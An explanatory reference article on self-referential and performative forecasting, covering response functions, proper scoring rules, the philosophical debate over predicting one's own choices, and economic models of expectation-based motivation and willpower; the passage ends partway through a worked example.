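# Self-referential forecasting: when an agent's prediction of its own behaviour changes that behaviour

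## What a self-referential forecast is

A self-referential forecast is a probability that an agent assigns to its own future act, where assigning it can change how likely the act is. One example comes from *The Theory And Practice Of Predicting One's Own Behavior*, a post on the blog of Beeminder, a service that charges users when they fall behind on their goals. The writer puts the chance of keeping up a year-long streak on Duolingo, a language-learning app, at 75%. Saying so raises the chance to 90%, presumably because breaking the streak would now be a little embarrassing. The 75% forecast is then out of date, and stating 90% instead may change the chance again.

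A 75% forecast of rain does not affect the weather, but forecasts about people often affect the behaviour they predict. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, whoever produces that outcome. A self-referential forecast is a performative prediction in which the forecaster also produces the outcome.

### The response function

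The agent's forecast is q, a number between 0 and 1. The response function f(q) is the actual chance of the act when the agent's forecast is q. The term "response function" comes from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, where it links a prediction to the outcome the prediction causes. For the Duolingo streak, f(0.75) = 0.90.

A forecast q is self-confirming if f(q) = q, meaning that it is accurate once the agent has made it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. The 75% forecast is not self-confirming, and a 90% forecast would be only if f(0.90) = 0.90, which the example doesn't specify.

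Observing that a forecast of 75% makes the chance 90% shows that f is above q at that point, but it doesn't determine the self-confirming forecast. Suppose f(q) = 0.75 + 0.2q, an invented line that fits the example. A forecast of 90% then makes the chance 93%, and the self-confirming forecast, where q = 0.75 + 0.2q, is about 94%. The line f(q) = 0.6 + 0.4q also turns 75% into 90%, but its only self-confirming forecast is 100%.

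If f is constant, the forecast is ordinary, because the prediction doesn't affect the behaviour. For example, if f(q) = 0.6 for every q, the agent has a 60% chance of acting whatever it predicts, so 60% is the only accurate forecast.

If f rises, the forecast is to some degree self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example is a video platform: the platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a simple rising function,

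f(q) = αq + (1 − α)p,

where p is the chance that the event would have had anyway and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence. Take p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A forecast of 80% lifts the chance to 70%, which is a real effect and still leaves the forecast wrong. The only self-confirming forecast is 60%, just as it would be with no influence at all. At α = 1 things are very different: f(q) = q everywhere, every forecast comes true, and accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer one figure to another. Everyday talk of "self-fulfilling" predictions runs these two situations together.

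If f falls as the forecast rises, the forecast is self-defeating. Drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. Beeminder's post gives the example of a person who learns that they have a high chance of accidentally taking a fatal dose of medicine. They would double-check the dosage, and the chance would drop. Suppose a student forecasts that she will miss a deadline with probability q, and f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. If she is sure that she will make it, she dawdles and has an 80% chance of missing it. If she puts the chance of missing it at 90%, she gets scared and cuts it to 26%. Only a forecast of 50% is correct, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If f has no jumps, a self-confirming forecast always exists, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed for public predictions in the 1950s.

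Real response functions can curve or change direction. Chan also considers a "reversion" function, in which confident predictions pull the chance back towards 50%. His example is an election in which a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the chance of victory would be 80% without a forecast, a forecast of 50% leaves it unchanged, a forecast of 90% lowers it to about 61%, and a forecast of roughly 73% is self-confirming. The same pattern could occur in one person, who works steadily when the outcome looks open and coasts when it looks safe.

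### What "I will do it" can express

"I will finish it by Friday" can express a credence (the probability the speaker privately holds), serve as a report (the probability the speaker states to others), or express an intention. An intention carries an element of commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intending to do something is more than having a strongest desire to do it.

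A person's report differs from their credence whenever they exaggerate, or shade a figure down to leave room for failure. A report influences the act by creating an audience, and with it a reputation to protect, whereas a credence can influence the act without an audience. An example from the community site LessWrong is the belief "I'm confident", which can raise a person's confidence without anyone saying it aloud. So a claim about f(q) has to specify whether q is the credence or the report. The two are the same number for an honest agent, but if an agent says 90% while believing 60%, each number may have its own effect, and the effects may be opposite.

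Intention is harder to separate from forecasting, since the same words can express both. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) uses "prediction" broadly enough to cover estimates of the future, orders and expressions of intention. She distinguishes an estimate from an expression of intention by the justification the speaker would give for it. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who hasn't opened the textbook can say this as an estimate and support it with evidence. A student who plans to hand in a blank paper because she wants to leave the course can say it as an expression of intention, and she would justify it with her reason for acting.

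In an example from Anscombe, a man buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include milk but the man's basket doesn't, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made one in his list. A self-referential forecast is odd because it can be corrected in either place. When an agent's 90% forecast that it will do something looks too high, it can lower the figure, as the detective would correct his list, or make itself more likely to act, as the man would by going back for the milk.

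An intention also doesn't determine how likely a person thinks they are to act on it. A runner can fully intend to train tomorrow and, knowing her record, put the chance at 75%. But the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that few philosophers would say a person intends to win a lottery while believing the chance to be one in a million, however much the person wants to win. Some philosophers hold the much stronger view that intending to act entails believing that one will. *Why Cognitivism?* examines the standard arguments for this view and finds none compelling. The runner looks like a counterexample, though the view's defenders have replies.

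### One agent, or a forecaster and a public

The best-known account of predictions that make themselves true is about a crowd. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and much of its money is readily available, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined the prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false conception come true. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that makes itself false, only in a footnote.

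Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on a bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability q that the bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper could print a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% and be exactly right. The bank's prospects would be very different in each case.

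In both stories the forecaster and the actors are different people. Each depositor decides only about their own account, not whether the bank fails. The newspaper can study f as a fact about its readers, and its only means of making them behave as forecast is the forecast itself. Merton also described a case with only one person, an anxious student who is convinced he will fail, spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails.

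The student's f may have the same shape as the bank's, but his position is different. Economists who study public forecasts can treat a private forecast as harmless, since nobody reacts to it, but the student's private forecast does harm because he reacts to it himself. Unlike the newspaper, he can also perform the act himself, by picking up the book. The chance that he will depends on his forecast and on everything else that bears on his choice, including what he makes of the forecast. His f describes how he would respond, and he may be able to respond otherwise, so it is much less like a law that he could look up.

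The depositors in a bank run also misunderstand what is happening, because they think they were right about the bank all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this kind of mistake part of the definition. At least some of the actors must think their belief reflects reality when in fact it has created that reality. He therefore excludes driving on the left in Britain, since every driver knows that the custom holds because everyone expects it to. A self-aware forecaster is closer to those drivers than to the depositors. The writer of the Duolingo forecast, for example, knows exactly why the number moved, so the forecast doesn't meet Biggs's definition. Merton's definition also requires the belief to start out false, which a self-confirming forecast doesn't have to do.

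Biggs's counterfactual test is one part of his account that does carry over. The test is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which it would not if f is flat. This is harder to apply than it looks, because a person who forecasts 90% and succeeds may have been helped by the forecast or may have known that the task was easy.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if acts that it forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Their probabilities rose and fell with how often it rained, but were too high.

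Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said "30%" every day would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten days but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier wanted a score that rewarded sharper forecasts without tempting forecasters to "play the system" by stating something other than what they believed.

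Brier's solution was to penalise the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For a single event, the Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. On that version, the ten forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

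To see why honesty is the best policy under this score, take an agent with a credence of 0.7 that reports r. Its expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term on the right is zero when r = 0.7 and positive otherwise. The average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can remove it.

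If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same agent would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so it would do best to feign certainty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to score best by reporting their actual credence, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is proper, with the penalty counted as a negative score. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

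The proviso carries the whole argument. The calculation held the chance at 0.7 while r varied. For a self-referential forecast the chance is f(r), and the expected penalty becomes

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The last term, previously a constant 0.21, now depends on the report and shrinks as the probability of the act approaches 0 or 1. An agent that wants a good score therefore has a reason to care about what its report makes it do, as well as whether the report is accurate.

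What happens therefore depends on the shape of f and on what the agent does once it knows that shape. How does forecasting an act change the agent's motive to carry it out? If the agent keeps revising its forecast, does the forecast settle on a value? What kind of payment, if any, gives an agent a reason to forecast honestly when it can make its own forecast come true?

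## Whether an agent can forecast an act it is still deciding on

The response function f(q) takes a forecast q as its input, and some philosophers deny that an agent has one while it is still making up its mind. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. A friend who knows her tastes can put the chance of red at 70%, and the diner could have done the same that morning. But Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that she can't rationally assign a probability to red while she is choosing. Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes Spohn's remark that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things under one's own control, and replies that he does not find it absurd.

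### The arguments for the thesis

One argument is that a credence about an act the agent is still deciding on would be of no use in making the decision. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with a person wondering whether to get out of bed. Suppose she thinks she will probably stay there. If she takes this as a reason to get up and it convinces her, she will probably get up, and her forecast is out of date. If she takes it as a reason to stay, she is overlooking that the choice is hers and that she can prove the forecast wrong by getting up. So the forecast gives her no sensible reason to choose either option.

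The decision theorist James Joyce rejects the thesis that an agent can't forecast an act it is still deciding on. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) reports that he nevertheless thinks "I will probably do it, so I should" is always a fallacy. However, decision theory doesn't need that inference. The expected value of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given the act, and the calculation doesn't use the probability of the act itself. An agent can therefore have that probability without using it to decide what to do.

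The betting argument is meant to establish a stronger conclusion, that there is no credence to have. Decision theorists often measure credences by betting prices. If 70 cents is a person's fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. Suppose the diner can bet on her own choice, and she prefers red by an amount worth 10 cents to her. She would pay anything up to $1 for a bet on red, since she can order red and collect. She would also pay up to 90 cents for a bet on white, since a profit of 10 cents would make up for ordering it. Her two prices add up to $1.90, but the probabilities of two exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. The prices reflect what she can bring about and how much she minds doing it, so nobody could infer a credence from them.

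Liu and Price make the same point using the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose gamble A is worth 5 units to an agent, and gamble B pays 2 units if she accepts A and 3 if she refuses it. Accepting both is worth 7 units, accepting only A is worth 5, accepting only B is worth 3, and accepting neither is worth 0. She should therefore accept both, and working this out doesn't require her degree of belief that she will accept A.

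Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that if offering a bet changes the probability of the event, betting prices stop being a good guide to probabilities, but the probabilities may still exist. Joyce similarly concludes that these credences are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent. Both replies work if a credence is a state of mind that betting normally reveals, but not if it is only a disposition to bet, as in Ramsey's theory. Even then, Liu and Price think the theory is trivial to extend to present choices. Their example is an agent whose phone assistant estimates his next act from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If the assistant's estimates count as his wherever he has none of his own, he has credences about his present choices.

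Levi's main argument doesn't depend on betting. He calls an option admissible if the principles of rational choice don't rule it out. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent that assigns probabilities to its own options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
2. It therefore gives no chance to any inadmissible option.
3. An option is available to an agent only if the agent thinks it might choose it.
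4. So every available option is admissible, and the principles of choice have nothing left to rule out.

Since those principles do sometimes rule options out, Levi concludes that the agent can't be assigning the probabilities. He defended this view against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), where he conceded that someone who accepted idle principles of choice could escape the argument.

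Hájek rejects most of the steps. Rational agents can doubt their own rationality, and their evidence usually requires them to. Step 3 also uses "available" oddly, because a diner who is certain she will order the red can still order the white. His strongest objection is that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational. It deliberates to find out, and until it does, it still gives the inadmissible options some probability. This objection doesn't apply to an ideal agent that sees the answer immediately, but such an agent has nothing to deliberate about.

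He also argues that banning these credences has strange consequences. Suppose a person is weighing job offers from two universities, and one raises its salary by $10,000. Even before deciding, she would naturally think that she has become more likely to go there. The ban would also spread to other beliefs. If a man is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, and he can't have a credence about going, he can't have one about her worrying either. His credences would vanish when he started deliberating and return when he stopped, without his learning anything that justified either change.

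Katia Vavova thinks Hájek has attacked the wrong version of the thesis. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), she takes the thesis to be that when deciding what to do, it isn't rational to use evidence about what one is likely to do. This version is compatible with having a credence about the job offer, and the person lying in bed is a good example of why someone might believe it.

### Partial intentions

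Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person deliberating about an act isn't trying to find out whether she will do it, since she can make either answer true. On Joyce's model, by contrast, deliberation consists partly of changing beliefs. An agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises and falls as it learns how good the act would be, and when the agent becomes certain, it has decided. Joyce follows David Velleman in holding that this isn't wishful thinking, because the belief tends to make itself true.

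Liu and Price argue that the disagreement between Ramsey and Joyce is mostly about words. Both recognise a state that is about the act, comes in degrees and strengthens as the agent moves towards acting. Ramsey classifies it as an intention and Joyce as a belief. Joyce also accepts that an agent who is still deciding may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, which he calls evidential autonomy. Liu and Price explain this by the "transparency" of questions about one's own present state of mind. A person who is asked whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her beliefs.

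The choice of words matters more when the agent reports a number. If an agent that is still deciding says "70%", it may be reporting how strongly it leans towards the act, or estimating from its record how the decision will turn out. A person who leans strongly towards going to the gym may know from experience that she will end up on the sofa. If she reports her leaning as a forecast, she will be badly calibrated, even if she is sincere. The 75% for the Duolingo streak makes sense as an estimate, whether or not partial intentions are beliefs.

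### An agent that defies the forecast

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) describes a machine that predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If he learns that someone has given an act of his a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see the prediction. If the researchers are going to show it to him, the machine can't give what he will actually do a probability above 50%.

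Bob's response function is f(q) = 1 when q is below 0.5 and f(q) = 0 otherwise. No forecast is self-confirming, because f jumps from above the forecast to below it without equalling it. If Bob's defiance were gradual and partly random, so that f(q) = 1 − q, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. Askell rules this out by assuming that Bob doesn't leave his choice to chance.

The puzzle assumes that some process always predicts accurately, that Bob sees its prediction, and that he always defies the prediction he sees. These assumptions can't all be true. Askell concludes that "deliberation limits prediction", meaning that even with full information nobody can always predict what a free agent will do. This is weaker than Levi's thesis because it allows an agent to forecast its own choices accurately much of the time. It is also broader, because it applies to other people's forecasts too.

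Bob could also be his own prediction machine, forecasting his acts and then doing the opposite. Askell sees a possible way out if Bob can't avoid forming an accurate forecast between settling on an act and carrying it out, because he could then never defy his final forecast. She also argues, against Joyce, that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, it isn't fallacious for him to consider what he expected to do. The person in bed had no such interest in her forecast. Someone who would be embarrassed to fall short of a figure she has announced does have one, so the argument that forecasts are irrelevant to deciding doesn't apply to her.

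Askell compares the puzzle to the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any supposed tester, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. Bob's case has the same logical structure because he does the opposite of what the machine predicts.

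The analogy has limits. If the tester existed, so would the program that defies it, which is why the tester can't exist. But a person may not always be able to defy a forecast, so we could conclude that Bob can't defy the machine rather than that the machine can't exist. People usually resolve the grandfather paradox this way, by concluding that a time traveller couldn't kill his own grandfather. Bob's act is also decidable, since anyone who knows he is a rebel and reads the machine's screen over his shoulder can predict it perfectly. Finally, the tester has to answer yes or no, whereas a forecaster can give a probability, which makes an accurate forecast possible if f has no jumps.

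### Why the future looks open from inside

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that the same kind of interference explains why the future seems open to the people living in it. She imagines asking a computer that answers factual questions whether the next word on its screen will be "no". If it prints "no", it is wrong because the word is "no". If it prints "yes", it is wrong because the word isn't "no". A second computer could answer correctly. The first fails because its answer changes the fact the question is about, not because it lacks information. If the question is whether the word will be "yes", both answers are correct, just as every forecast comes true when f(q) = q.

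People are in a similar position because their thoughts affect what they do. Ismael describes a person who agonises all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious option. Her partner says he knew she would, and in a burst of anger she does the opposite. Any forecast of her own act can become a reason to do something else, so she can't establish what she will do independently of what she thinks about it. On this account, her future is open to her even if an outside observer sees only an orderly sequence of events.

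Ismael adds that an agent's decision "screens off" its history. Its habits and upbringing affect the act through the decision, so once it knows what it has decided, knowing about them doesn't help it predict the act. She concludes that an agent trying to predict its own choice can only choose. But a decision can't screen off anything before the agent has made it. Hájek points out that until then, the agent can use its past choices in similar situations as evidence, and perhaps a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Ismael also allows that mood, hunger and strength of will can affect an act without going through the decision, and that people decide to stop gambling and then don't stop. Past behaviour is useful evidence about such lapses even after the decision. And although an agent may be able to overturn any forecast, it often doesn't want to.

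### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced Professor Procrastinate, who receives an invitation to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. Declining falls in between, because someone else can then do the job. He is able to write the review but predicts that he won't. "Possibilists" think he should accept, since accepting is part of the best thing he can do. "Actualists", including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, since he would not write the review if he accepted.

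White points out that the argument about the person in bed doesn't apply here, because Procrastinate is deciding whether to accept the review and his forecast is about whether he will write it. Suppose that a written review is worth 10, declining 4 and a broken promise 0. Accepting is worth 10 times the chance that he writes the review, so he should accept only if that chance is above 40%. But the forecast may change that chance. If a forecast of 30% alarms him into clearing a week for the work, his chance of finishing might rise to 60%, and then he should accept.

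Berislav Marušić objects that someone who merely predicts what he will do, when it is up to him, is evading the decision. White replies with the example of a man who always ends up being cruel to his mother on the phone and is wondering whether to call her on Mother's Day. The man can't settle now how he will speak later, because he suspects he would abandon any resolution he made. He can admit this and still accept that he would be responsible for what he said, and White thinks he should probably send an email instead.

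White thinks that only some forecasts of failure justify settling for second best. Pierre, another of his examples, is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while doing so will impress the popular crowd. White rejects this reasoning, though a simple comparison of expected values might support it. On his "anti-opportunism" constraint, a reason for the second-best option counts only if it doesn't conflict with the best option. Sparing a mother's feelings can justify the email because it is also a reason to call and be kind, whereas Pierre's wish to impress the crowd conflicts with keeping the secret and so can't justify the betrayal. By this test, Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets reviewed, but not because he would like the afternoon off.

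White's example of Patty, who is trying to give up smoking, is closer to a self-fulfilling forecast. She expects to relapse, so she keeps a nearly full packet to save $10. Having cigarettes in the house makes her more likely to relapse. The anti-opportunism constraint doesn't forbid this, since saving money is compatible with giving up for good. White considers a further rule against undermining one's own efforts but isn't sure it is needed, because the benefits of quitting may outweigh $10 anyway.

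*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026, draft) begins with cases where people predict that they will do what they think they should. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to do it. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is "impervious", meaning that nothing the person does will affect it. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, its outcome may be uncertain and impervious. The marriage is certain but not impervious, because it depends on a decision that the woman is certain she will make.

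An opponent could say that she is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi therefore describes a man who is certain because of what a trusted friend tells him. The friend predicts that the man will adopt a child. The man believes it, but he doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend expects him to. As he gradually comes to see them that way, his confidence in the forecast can only grow. He doesn't have to put the forecast out of his mind to decide.

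This goes further than White, who treats a forecast of the choice an agent is making as irrelevant to that choice, and leaves open whether the agent can have such a forecast. Hieronymi's example convincingly shows an agent who has one. But it works because the man has no urge to defy his friend, so a forecast of near-certainty is still accurate after he hears it. If Bob believed such a forecast, he would be wrong. When prediction and decision conflict, Hieronymi largely agrees with White. She thinks it would be irresponsible for Procrastinate simply to redouble his resolve, and that he should decline or find a way to make himself write, such as a side bet.

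### Which forecasts the thesis rules out

Even if Levi is right, his thesis excludes only forecasts of the choice an agent is now making. Someone who forecasts that she will keep up a language streak for a year is predicting hundreds of later choices. Ramsey allowed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", though he thought that she had to dissociate herself from her future self to do so. The thesis also permits forecasts that an agent makes before she starts deliberating, and these can affect her later choice. A person who told her colleagues on Monday that she was 75% likely to finish by Friday may still feel pressure on Friday morning to live up to that figure.

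On Joyce's model, an agent can have partial credences about an act while it is still deciding, although they may reflect what it is inclined to do rather than what it has done in the past. If Hájek's objections succeed, it can also have ordinary estimates. A prohibition on all self-referential forecasts would have to cover later voluntary acts as well. Marušić's charge of evasion comes closest to such a prohibition, and White has a good answer to it.

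Vavova's version would let an agent forecast its present choice but not use the forecast as evidence in making it. This restricts how the agent should reason, while f describes what the forecast causes. A student who panics at her own forecast of failure and starts to work hasn't used the forecast as evidence, but it has still changed what she does.

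## How a forecast of one's own conduct changes the motive to act

A forecast changes what an agent does only if something connects it to the agent's motives. The writer of the Duolingo forecast would have been embarrassed to break the streak, and the student who panics is afraid of failing. Economists and psychologists have modelled several other connections, which give the response function f different shapes. A confident forecast usually makes the act more likely, but through any of these connections it can also make the act less likely.

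### A stake in being right

The simplest case is an agent that wants its forecast to be accurate. Suppose it has forecast an act with probability q and will lose k times its Brier score. The accuracy stake, k, measures how much the score matters compared with the other costs and benefits of acting. It could stand for money, reputation or private annoyance at being wrong. If the agent acts, it loses k(1 − q)², and if it doesn't, it loses kq². Acting instead of not acting therefore changes its payoff by

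kq² − k(1 − q)² = k(2q − 1).

A forecast of 90% adds 0.8k to the motive to act. A forecast of 50% adds nothing, because the penalty is the same whether or not the agent acts. A forecast of 20% subtracts 0.6k, which gives the agent a motive not to act, because its forecast would score worse if it did.

A small model turns this into a response function. The model is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Let b be the net benefit of acting, leaving the score aside. On the day, the agent also faces a random extra cost, which is positive if it has a headache and negative if a meeting is cancelled. It acts if b + k(2q − 1) is greater than this cost. If the cost follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one) with centre zero and spread s, the chance of the act is

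f(q) = σ((b + k(2q − 1))/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals one half at z = 0. If b = 0.2 and s = 1, the agent slightly favours acting and has a 55% chance of doing so when nothing depends on its forecast.

| Forecast q | f(q) if k = 0 | f(q) if k = 1 | f(q) if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 40% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
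| 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 95% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

With k = 1, the only self-confirming forecast is about 60%. With k = 3, there are three, at about 10%, 40% and 95%. The agent's task and its slight preference for doing it are the same in every case, but with k = 3 it could correctly forecast either near-certain success or probable failure.

The slope of f is never more than k/(2s). If k is at most 2s, f can't rise faster than the forecast, so only one forecast is self-confirming. With a larger stake there can be several, but there may still be only one. For example, if b is 0.5 instead of 0.2, a stake of 3 leaves only one, at about 96%, because the act is attractive enough to outweigh the effect of a low forecast.

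The effect of a forecast on the motive to act also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, acting instead of not acting changes the payoff by k ln(q/(1 − q)), which grows without limit as the forecast q approaches 1. At a forecast of 99%, the change is 4.6k, compared with 0.98k under the Brier score. If b = 0 and k = s, the logarithmic score gives f(q) = q, so any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 equals the actual probability of acting.

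Bob, who defies forecasts, has a negative k because he gains by proving them wrong. If k is large and negative and b is small, f falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the forecast passes 50%.

Most people are more embarrassed by falling short of a forecast than by beating it, whereas the Brier score penalises both errors equally. Someone who gives herself a 20% chance of finishing and then finishes is more likely to be congratulated than blamed. If her penalty after a forecast of q is kq² for failing and nothing for succeeding, the forecast adds kq² to her motive to act. A low forecast then gives her little encouragement, but it never gives her a reason to fail. The Duolingo example seems closer to this case, since nobody would have minded if a forecast of 75% had proved too low.

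### Expectations as a reference point

A forecast can also affect a person who doesn't care about accuracy, because people judge outcomes by comparing them with what they expected. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of an employee who expects a salary of $60,000 and experiences $50,000 as a loss, even if it leaves her richer than before.

In their theory, an outcome has a value in itself, which they call consumption utility, and a further value that depends on whether it is a gain or a loss relative to what the person recently expected. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. A plan is a personal equilibrium if the person wants to carry it out when she expects to do so.

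Their main example is a shopper for whom a pair of shoes is worth $1 in itself. Suppose the shoes cost $1.50 and, for illustration, that she counts gains relative to what she expected at face value and losses at three times face value. If she expects to buy the shoes, buying them gives her 1 − 1.50 = −0.50, with no gain or loss relative to her expectation. Not buying them gives her a gain of 1.50 in money and a loss of shoes that counts as 3, for a total of −1.50, so she buys them.

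If she expects not to buy them, buying gives her the same −0.50, plus a gain of 1 for the shoes, minus 4.50 for the money, for a total of −4. Not buying gives her 0, so she doesn't buy. Expecting to buy and expecting not to buy are both personal equilibria, and with these weights both remain so at any price between $0.50 and $2.

At $1.50, she buys if she forecasts more than an 80% chance of buying and doesn't if she forecasts less, so f jumps from 0 to 1 at 80%. A forecast of 70%, for example, leads to no purchase. At exactly 80% she is indifferent, so buying with an 80% chance is also consistent with her expectations, although Kőszegi and Rabin describe this equilibrium as unstable.

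The shopper ends up with −0.50 if she expects to buy and 0 if she doesn't, so she would be better off planning not to buy. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best of the personal equilibria the preferred one. When the price is certain, the preferred plan is to buy only if the shoes cost less than the $1 they are worth in themselves. But someone who has already formed an expectation may be stuck with a worse plan. At 80 cents, a shopper who expects not to buy the shoes won't buy them, even though planning to buy would have left her better off.

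Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same reasoning to a taxi driver who decides at midday whether to keep working. Suppose the effort of driving all afternoon is worth $60 to her, her morning earnings were as she expected, and losses again count three times as much as gains. By their formula, if she had forecast a 90% chance of working that afternoon, she will continue for anything above about $35. If she had forecast a 10% chance, she will want about $104. With the high forecast, she mostly expected both the money and the effort, so going home feels like losing income, while the effort of working hardly feels like a loss.

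These expectations can also reduce the motive to act. If the shopper is certain that she will get the shoes for 40 cents, she will pay up to $1.20 when the price turns out to be higher. If she is certain that she will get them for nothing, she will pay only up to $1, because paying anything feels like a loss compared with what she expected. By the same logic, a person who expects to finish an essay in an hour may be quicker to abandon it in the third hour than someone who expected it to take all day, even if both were equally sure that they would finish.

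Doing better than expected can have a similar effect. Kőszegi and Rabin sought to explain why New York taxi drivers in some studies stopped sooner when they earned more early in the day. In their theory, a driver treats her expected income as a target. If she thought she had a 50% chance of working in the afternoon, she needs $60 to continue after earning what she expected in the morning, but only about $53 after earning $20 less. Unexpectedly high earnings make her more willing to go home.

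The timing of a forecast matters because these preferences depend on expectations from the recent past. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a person learns five minutes beforehand that she won't receive $100 she has long been expecting. She changes her belief immediately but still feels the loss. Similarly, someone who has expected all week to skip a run may gain little motivation by telling herself at the door that she is 95% likely to go. Kőszegi and Rabin leave it to judgement which expectations are recent enough to count.

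They also assume that people correctly predict their own behaviour, so the theory allows only self-confirming forecasts. It can show that "I will" and "I won't" would each come true if believed, but not how someone with an inaccurate forecast would arrive at either. They admit that people may give losses too much weight because they underestimate how quickly they will adapt.

### Today's act as evidence about later ones

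A person trying to stop smoking may care about today's cigarette mainly because smoking it would suggest that they will smoke tomorrow too. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases a theory of willpower on this idea. The theory starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that.

Suppose a person can have a reward of 55 now or 100 tomorrow, and she values each reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Today the options are worth 55 and 50 to her, so she takes the immediate reward. When the same choice is a week away, they are worth 6.9 and 11.1, so she plans to wait for the larger reward. Each time she makes this plan, she will break it when the smaller reward becomes available.

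Now suppose she faces the choice today and in each of the next two weeks, and expects to repeat today's choice each time. Giving in is worth 55 + 6.9 + 3.7 = 65.5, and waiting is worth 50 + 11.1 + 6.3 = 67.4, so she waits. She would still wait if she expected giving in today to lower her chance of waiting on the later occasions by only about 73 percentage points, and with a longer series a smaller drop would be enough.

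In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that people come to treat similar choices as test cases in this way and experience the extra motivation as willpower. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, he compares a person's successive states of mind to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat but all do better if they cooperate.

The comparison doesn't explain why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. A person who knew exactly how strong her will was could forgive herself a lapse and start again, so the threat of collapse wouldn't deter her. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, propose that people don't know how strong their will is and can't accurately remember how strong a past temptation felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did.

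In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person faces temptation twice, say on Saturday and Sunday. Each morning she decides whether to try to abstain, and if she tries, she decides in the afternoon whether to hold out. Here is a numerical case that fits their assumptions:

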